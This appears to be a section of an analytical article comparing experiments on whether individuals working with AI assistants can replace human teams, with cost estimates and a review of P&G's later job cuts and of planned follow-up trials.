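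AI also seems to help more when people can divide the work. A person making an ad can give the text to the AI while working on the image. One person can draft a section of a product proposal and another can correct it. The video game couldn't be divided this way, because each player's best move depended on what the others did at that moment. The protocol at Gap Inc. limited how people could divide the work, since both had to talk first and then wait for a single draft. This could explain why it slowed people down even when the technology worked.

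People can use AI's output more safely when they can tell whether it is good. A clumsy headline in an ad is obvious at a glance, but a team checking a research paper cannot see the errors it has missed, and may stop looking if an AI assistant finds none. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* describes a related problem among twelve AI researchers in three teams, who had 100 minutes to produce a paper. Observers logged 33 uses of AI but recorded a decision to accept or change the output in only six. All three teams complained that results arrived faster than they could assess them. One participant wrote that "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work." The exercise had no teams without AI for comparison, and overloaded observers may have missed some decisions, so it suggests a cause but does not establish it.

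Quick feedback is not enough by itself. Players of the Super Mario game could see their score immediately, but their teams still did worse.

The last difference is what the AI can do. Ju and Aral provide the clearest evidence, because the same people working with the same AI made better text and worse images than human pairs did. GPT-4o wrote well but was weaker at judging which picture would appeal to people. A model that is better with images might remove that disadvantage, and the person with AI would then outperform the pair. Capability can also change how useful it is for AI systems to collaborate with each other. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) found that the effect of discussing ideas depended on which model the systems used.

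A stronger model would not solve every problem, however. The automated player was already better than most of its human teammates, but people had difficulty working with it. Newer models may be easier to work with because people can give them instructions and ask what they are doing, but these experiments did not test that.

### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Participants and task | AI | Comparison | Main result |
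|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Commercial and R&D professionals at P&G; product proposals | GPT-4 assistant | Individuals and pairs, with and without AI | No significant difference between individuals with AI and teams without it |
| Ju and Aral | 2,234 US adults; online ads | GPT-4o partner that could edit the ads | Person with AI or human pair | 50% more ads per person, 24% fewer per team; similar results on X |
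| Li and colleagues | 435 people in 122 teams, plus 139 individuals; articles and a business strategy | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | Teams with no AI, one AI or several; individuals with AI | AI added about 0.4 points out of 10 for teams; individuals with AI scored 0.4 below teams without it |
| *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* | 388 Gap Inc. employees; a plan in pairs, then individual writing | Microsoft Copilot for everyone | Fixed protocol or free use; "thought partner" or basic training | Protocol: 5 points lower out of 22; training: no significant difference in average score |
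| *Super Mario Meets AI* | Laboratory teams; cooperative video game | The game's automated player | Teams with and without an automated player | Worse team performance and more coordination failures |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Teams of researchers; checking published studies | AI as assistant or leader | Human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams | AI assistance gave no advantage over human-only teams; AI-led teams did much worse |

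## Should companies make teams smaller because of it?

The experiment does not justify a general cut in team size. It gives companies some reason to let one person with AI write a routine early proposal, and weaker reason to keep pairs when they want an exceptional proposal. It provides no evidence about developing, testing or launching a product. P&G has since announced smaller teams and thousands of job cuts, but it did not mention the experiment in its published explanation.

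### Save labour or look for better ideas?

*The Cybernetic Teammate* predicts that companies will respond in different ways. Some may focus on efficiency and have one person with AI do the work of a pair. Others may keep the pair and add AI in the hope of getting exceptional ideas, which is what P&G was interested in.

A company that has an AI assistant can give it to pairs as well as to individuals, so managers deciding on team size need to know what a second person adds once everyone has AI. The study's headline comparison, between individuals with AI and teams without it, is little help with this. Among participants with AI, pairs scored only 0.02 SD higher than individuals on average quality, but 15.1% of their proposals ranked in the top 10%, compared with 7.7% for individuals.

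### What does a second person cost?

The researchers' figure of more than a million dollars for a workshop of about 800 people works out at $1,250 or more each. Suppose a company has 100 product problems and wants at least one proposal for each. The table applies the experiment's results to three ways of staffing the work:

| Staffing for each problem | People | Cost | Average quality score | Expected proposals at the top-10% level | Proposals to read |
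|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One individual with AI | 100 | $125,000 | 0.37 SD | 7.7 | 100 |
| One team with AI | 200 | $250,000 | 0.39 SD | 15.1 | 100 |
| Two individuals with AI, working separately | 200 | $250,000 | 0.37 SD | 15.5 | 200 |

A company that cares about the average quality of its proposals should give each one to a single person with AI, which costs half as much as a two-person team with AI and produces almost the same quality. Adding the second person costs $1,250 and raises quality by 0.019 standard deviations, which makes sense only if a full standard deviation is worth more than about $66,000 per proposal.

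A company that cares about the best proposals may prefer teams. Adding a second person produces about 7.3 more top proposals per 100 problems, so each extra top proposal costs around $17,000. That is cheap if an exceptional proposal can lead to a successful product.

The $17,000 figure is very uncertain. The p-value of 0.061 implies a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 15 for the number of top proposals a second person adds per 100 problems. At the upper end, each extra top proposal would cost about $8,300. At the lower end, the company would pay for a second person and get no extra top proposals.

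Two individuals working separately do about as well as a two-person team. The results therefore support putting more people on a problem when the best idea matters most, but they do not show that those people should work together. However, teams produce half as many proposals to read, and individuals working separately might submit similar ideas.

These costs include a full day at a workshop for each person. The task itself took less than half an hour, so a company that didn't hold a workshop would pay far less. A pair would still cost about twice as much as an individual.

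### Could a better idea be worth hundreds of millions?

The researchers suggest that better early ideas could add "hundreds of millions of dollars" in expected revenue, which is a product's chance of success multiplied by the revenue that success would bring. The gain therefore depends on how much the chance of success rises and how big the product becomes.

For a one-percentage-point increase to add $200 million, the product would have to bring in $20 billion over its lifetime. That is almost three times what P&G's whole Grooming business sold in the year to June 2026 ($6.9 billion), according to the company's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual filing with the US securities regulator. With a ten-point increase, the product would need to bring in $2 billion, which is more plausible for a large brand over several years.

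The profit would also be much smaller than the revenue. P&G's net earnings that year were $16.1 billion on sales of $87.0 billion, or about 18.5 cents per dollar. At that rate, $200 million in revenue would produce about $37 million in profit, and less if customers bought the new product instead of an older P&G one.

Even $37 million is much more than the cost of a workshop, so it is reasonable to argue that early ideas cost little compared with the value of a successful product. But the experiment did not measure how much AI changes the chance of producing one. About 50 proposals in the experiment ranked in the top 10%, and products worth billions are far rarer than that.

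The researchers write that the best ideas were good enough to enter P&G's innovation pipeline. They could not observe later decisions and do not report how many ideas entered it, which conditions produced them, or whether any reached the shops. P&G could answer part of this question by tracking the 550 proposals. If people with AI wrote more of the proposals that passed the company's own tests, that would be better evidence than the evaluators' scores.

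### What did the experiment leave out?

Some advice to managers goes beyond the results. In an October 2025 Fortune column also called *The Cybernetic Teammate*, François Candelon, a fellow of the Harvard institute behind the study, advised companies to make cross-functional teams with AI their main unit for innovation. He wrote that smaller teams with AI could finish in weeks projects that used to take months. The experiment timed one short writing task, so it cannot support that forecast. The researchers put the gain for individuals with AI at about 9.6%, but Candelon put it at "nearly 40%", apparently because he read 0.37 standard deviations as a percentage.

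P&G's participants worked remotely for a day on early ideas, mostly with people they barely knew. Colleagues who know each other's strengths may work together better than strangers, so the experiment may understate what an established team can do. But it could also overstate the value of a teammate, because the researchers arranged meetings that a real team would have to find time for.

Participants in the experiment did not have to carry out their proposals, so a marketer working alone with AI could recommend a new seal for a refill pack without finding out whether a factory could make it. In a normal project, an R&D colleague might object at the first meeting. Without one, the problem could surface months later, when fixing it costs more. The time saved on the proposal would then be a small part of the project's total time.

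Participants also did not have to answer for a product that failed. In a company, somebody has to approve the budget and explain what went wrong, and an AI assistant cannot take on that responsibility. This does not always favour larger teams, since a single owner may feel more responsible than one member of a group. But cutting a team from two people to one removes someone who could refuse to approve a bad plan.

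Teams also train people. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites Linda Argote's 1999 argument that teams are the main place where organisations learn and retain knowledge. The participants had worked at P&G for about 11 years on average, so most had already learned how the company develops products. A new employee who works alone with AI might write an acceptable proposal without learning why experienced colleagues would reject it. In the BCG trial, using ChatGPT brought no extra learning, which gives some reason for concern.

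Finally, teams settle disagreements between departments. A chemist may want a stronger seal and a marketer a cheaper pack. If they work together, they have to agree on one before they submit. An individual with AI can ask the assistant to argue for the other department, but the assistant cannot commit that department's staff or money, so the departments still have to negotiate later.

The P&G experiment tested only individuals and pairs, so it provides no evidence about reducing a team of ten to five. The researchers suggest that having the essential kinds of expertise may matter more than the number of people. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, where teams had three to five members, individuals with AI scored below teams without it.

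### What has P&G done since?

P&G announced a restructuring on 5 June 2025, about two months after the working paper came out. In *Fueling Growth and Value Creation through Productivity* (2025), the company said it expected to cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs, or about 15% of that workforce, over two years. It also planned to stop selling some product categories and brands in individual markets and to reorganise its supply chain.

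One part of the plan sounds similar to the experiment. P&G wanted to make "roles broader, teams smaller, work more fulfilling and more efficient", partly through digitization and automation. *Accelerating Growth and Value Creation*, a section of P&G's annual report, adds that small teams with a wide range of skills would follow a product from consumer research to execution and end the "siloed approach to work".

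Neither account mentions generative AI or the experiment. The similar language and timing are not evidence that the study caused the restructuring. The plan also did not directly apply the headline finding, because a small team with a range of skills is different from one person with an AI assistant.

P&G and news organisations gave other reasons for the cuts. Bloomberg Law's *P&G Plans to Cut 15% of Office Jobs Over Next Two Years* (2025) cited weakening consumer sentiment and higher tariff costs. CBS News' *Procter & Gamble says it will cut 7,000 jobs* reported that the company wanted to raise productivity and cut costs. But *Procter & Gamble Is Laying Off 7,000 Jobs. Here's What We Know* (Davis, 2025) reported that P&G had told the Wall Street Journal the job losses were a reorganisation and not for "cost-cutting purposes". In its 2026 filing, P&G said the plan aimed to improve its "cost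 structure and competitiveness", so cost was at least part of the reason.

By 30 June 2026, P&G had about 104,000 employees, 4% fewer than a year earlier, and it attributed the fall to the restructuring. The company expects the restructuring to cost $1.5 billion to $2.0 billion before tax, and had incurred more than half of that by June 2026. Most of the severance packages were voluntary. These totals do not show whether product development teams became smaller, or whether AI made any of the cuts possible.

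P&G has linked a later round of cuts more closely to technology. In November 2026, it said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030 as it automates more of its supply chain (Morningstar, *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push*, 2026). Those jobs involve making and delivering products, so the cuts are not evidence that AI has replaced R&D and commercial staff like those in the experiment.

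### Are tiny teams outperforming whole departments?

Ethan Mollick, one of the study's authors, describes much larger changes than the experiment found. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) relays what he repeatedly hears from executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively. He writes that almost every company has a few teams of two or three people that have become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier and quickly finish projects that have occupied dozens of people for months.

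According to Mollick, these teams are also straining their companies. They do work that belongs to legal, marketing, engineering or sales without regard for those departments, which causes political infighting. Managers then have to work out how to coordinate the teams and train everyone else. He argues that most AI is still a "single-player technology", built for one person working with one AI or directing many agents. Giving 10,000 employees their own powerful assistants does not automatically make them work together better.

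Mollick's post contains no measurements of these teams' productivity, and the executives probably noticed the most successful cases. The teams may also be unusually skilled, or may have chosen projects that suit AI. Some of the apparent gain could come from leaving steps such as legal checks for other departments to do later.

The experiments provide little support for gains of that size. At P&G, an individual with AI used about a third as much working time as a team without AI. Ju and Aral found a 50% gain in ads per person, and Brodeur and colleagues found no advantage for AI-assisted research teams. But the P&G and advertising experiments used models from 2024 on tasks that took less than an hour, so they cannot rule out much larger gains for experienced users with current AI agents on long projects.

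Mollick's account of the strain has more support. The research sprint described in the previous section had a similar problem on a small scale, as AI produced results faster than the teams could assess them. Mollick also cites the Google study of an AI agent in more than 20 teams, in which the agent was useful but tended to contact senior people about minor problems. These studies make it plausible that faster individual work creates coordination problems, but neither measured the conflict between departments that Mollick describes.

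The successful groups in his account still had two or three people, about the same size as P&G's teams, so it does not suggest that everyone should work alone. If the executives are right, a group of that size can now take on more. A company could respond by giving small teams bigger projects rather than removing one person from every existing team.

### Would today's models give a different answer?

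AI systems have become far more capable since the experiment. Mollick notes that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof, while a company often learns whether a product idea was good only after trying to sell the product. Progress in mathematics is therefore limited evidence of how much better AI has become at judging product ideas.

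Stronger models could make a second person less necessary. An assistant that is better at chemistry could catch more of a marketer's technical mistakes, and one that points out flaws in weak ideas could help people choose which ideas to pursue. AI agents can also do some of the later work, such as analysing test results, so one person might take a proposal further before needing a colleague.

Stronger models could also make a second team member more valuable. If AI makes good drafts easy to produce, the hard part is deciding which one to fund, and the teams without AI at P&G seemed to be best at choosing among their own ideas. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for one person to spot. And if competitors have the same models, a company needs ideas based on knowledge the models lack, which different colleagues may have.

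In the earlier cost example, suppose a new model raised the share of individuals' proposals at the top-10% level to 12%, while the share for teams stayed at about 15%. The second person would add only three top proposals per 100 problems, at about $42,000 each. If the model instead raised individuals to 10% and teams to 25%, the second person would add 15, at about $8,300 each. These percentages are invented, and the experiment provides no evidence for one scenario over the other.

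The researchers suggest that the benefits they found may be a lower bound, because participants had little experience with prompting and the assistant was not designed for teams. They also describe their effect sizes as directional, since models change quickly. A larger benefit from AI would not settle whether teams should be smaller, because better tools and skills might help individuals and teams equally, which would leave the case for a second person unchanged.

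### What will new trials test?

De Stefano and Oseguera have registered a trial with the same four conditions as the P&G experiment. According to *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (2026), they planned to hire 330 freelancers through the website Upwork, run the trial between July and November 2026, and end the study in February 2027.

Participants can consult a supervisor who has company-specific information, which makes the task more like ordinary work than P&G's workshop was. The researchers will record when and how often participants ask the supervisor or their teammate for help, and what they discuss. They will also measure learning and the quality of the work. The trial could show whether people with AI stop consulting colleagues, and whether they lose useful knowledge as a result.

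The planned study is less likely to settle whether one person with AI can replace a pair. It would have only about 55 individuals or pairs in each condition, fewer than half as many as the P&G experiment. With one quality score per individual or pair, the margin of error for a difference between two conditions would be about 0.37 standard deviations, larger than the benefit of a human teammate at P&G.

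Another trial concerns the knowledge an AI colleague would need. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes an experiment at a large consulting firm that invited about 5,000 employees to create AI agents trained on their expertise. The firm offers a randomly chosen half of its roughly 300 teams credit for doing so, including recognition, promotion opportunities and intellectual property that employees can take with them if they leave.

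The trial's main outcome is whether employees sign up. Cullen and Perez-Truglia expect that career worries may lead some employees to put less effort into their AI coworker or to restrict who can use it. The trial does not measure how well teams perform, but it could show whether a company can count on employees to supply the knowledge that would let it operate with fewer of them.
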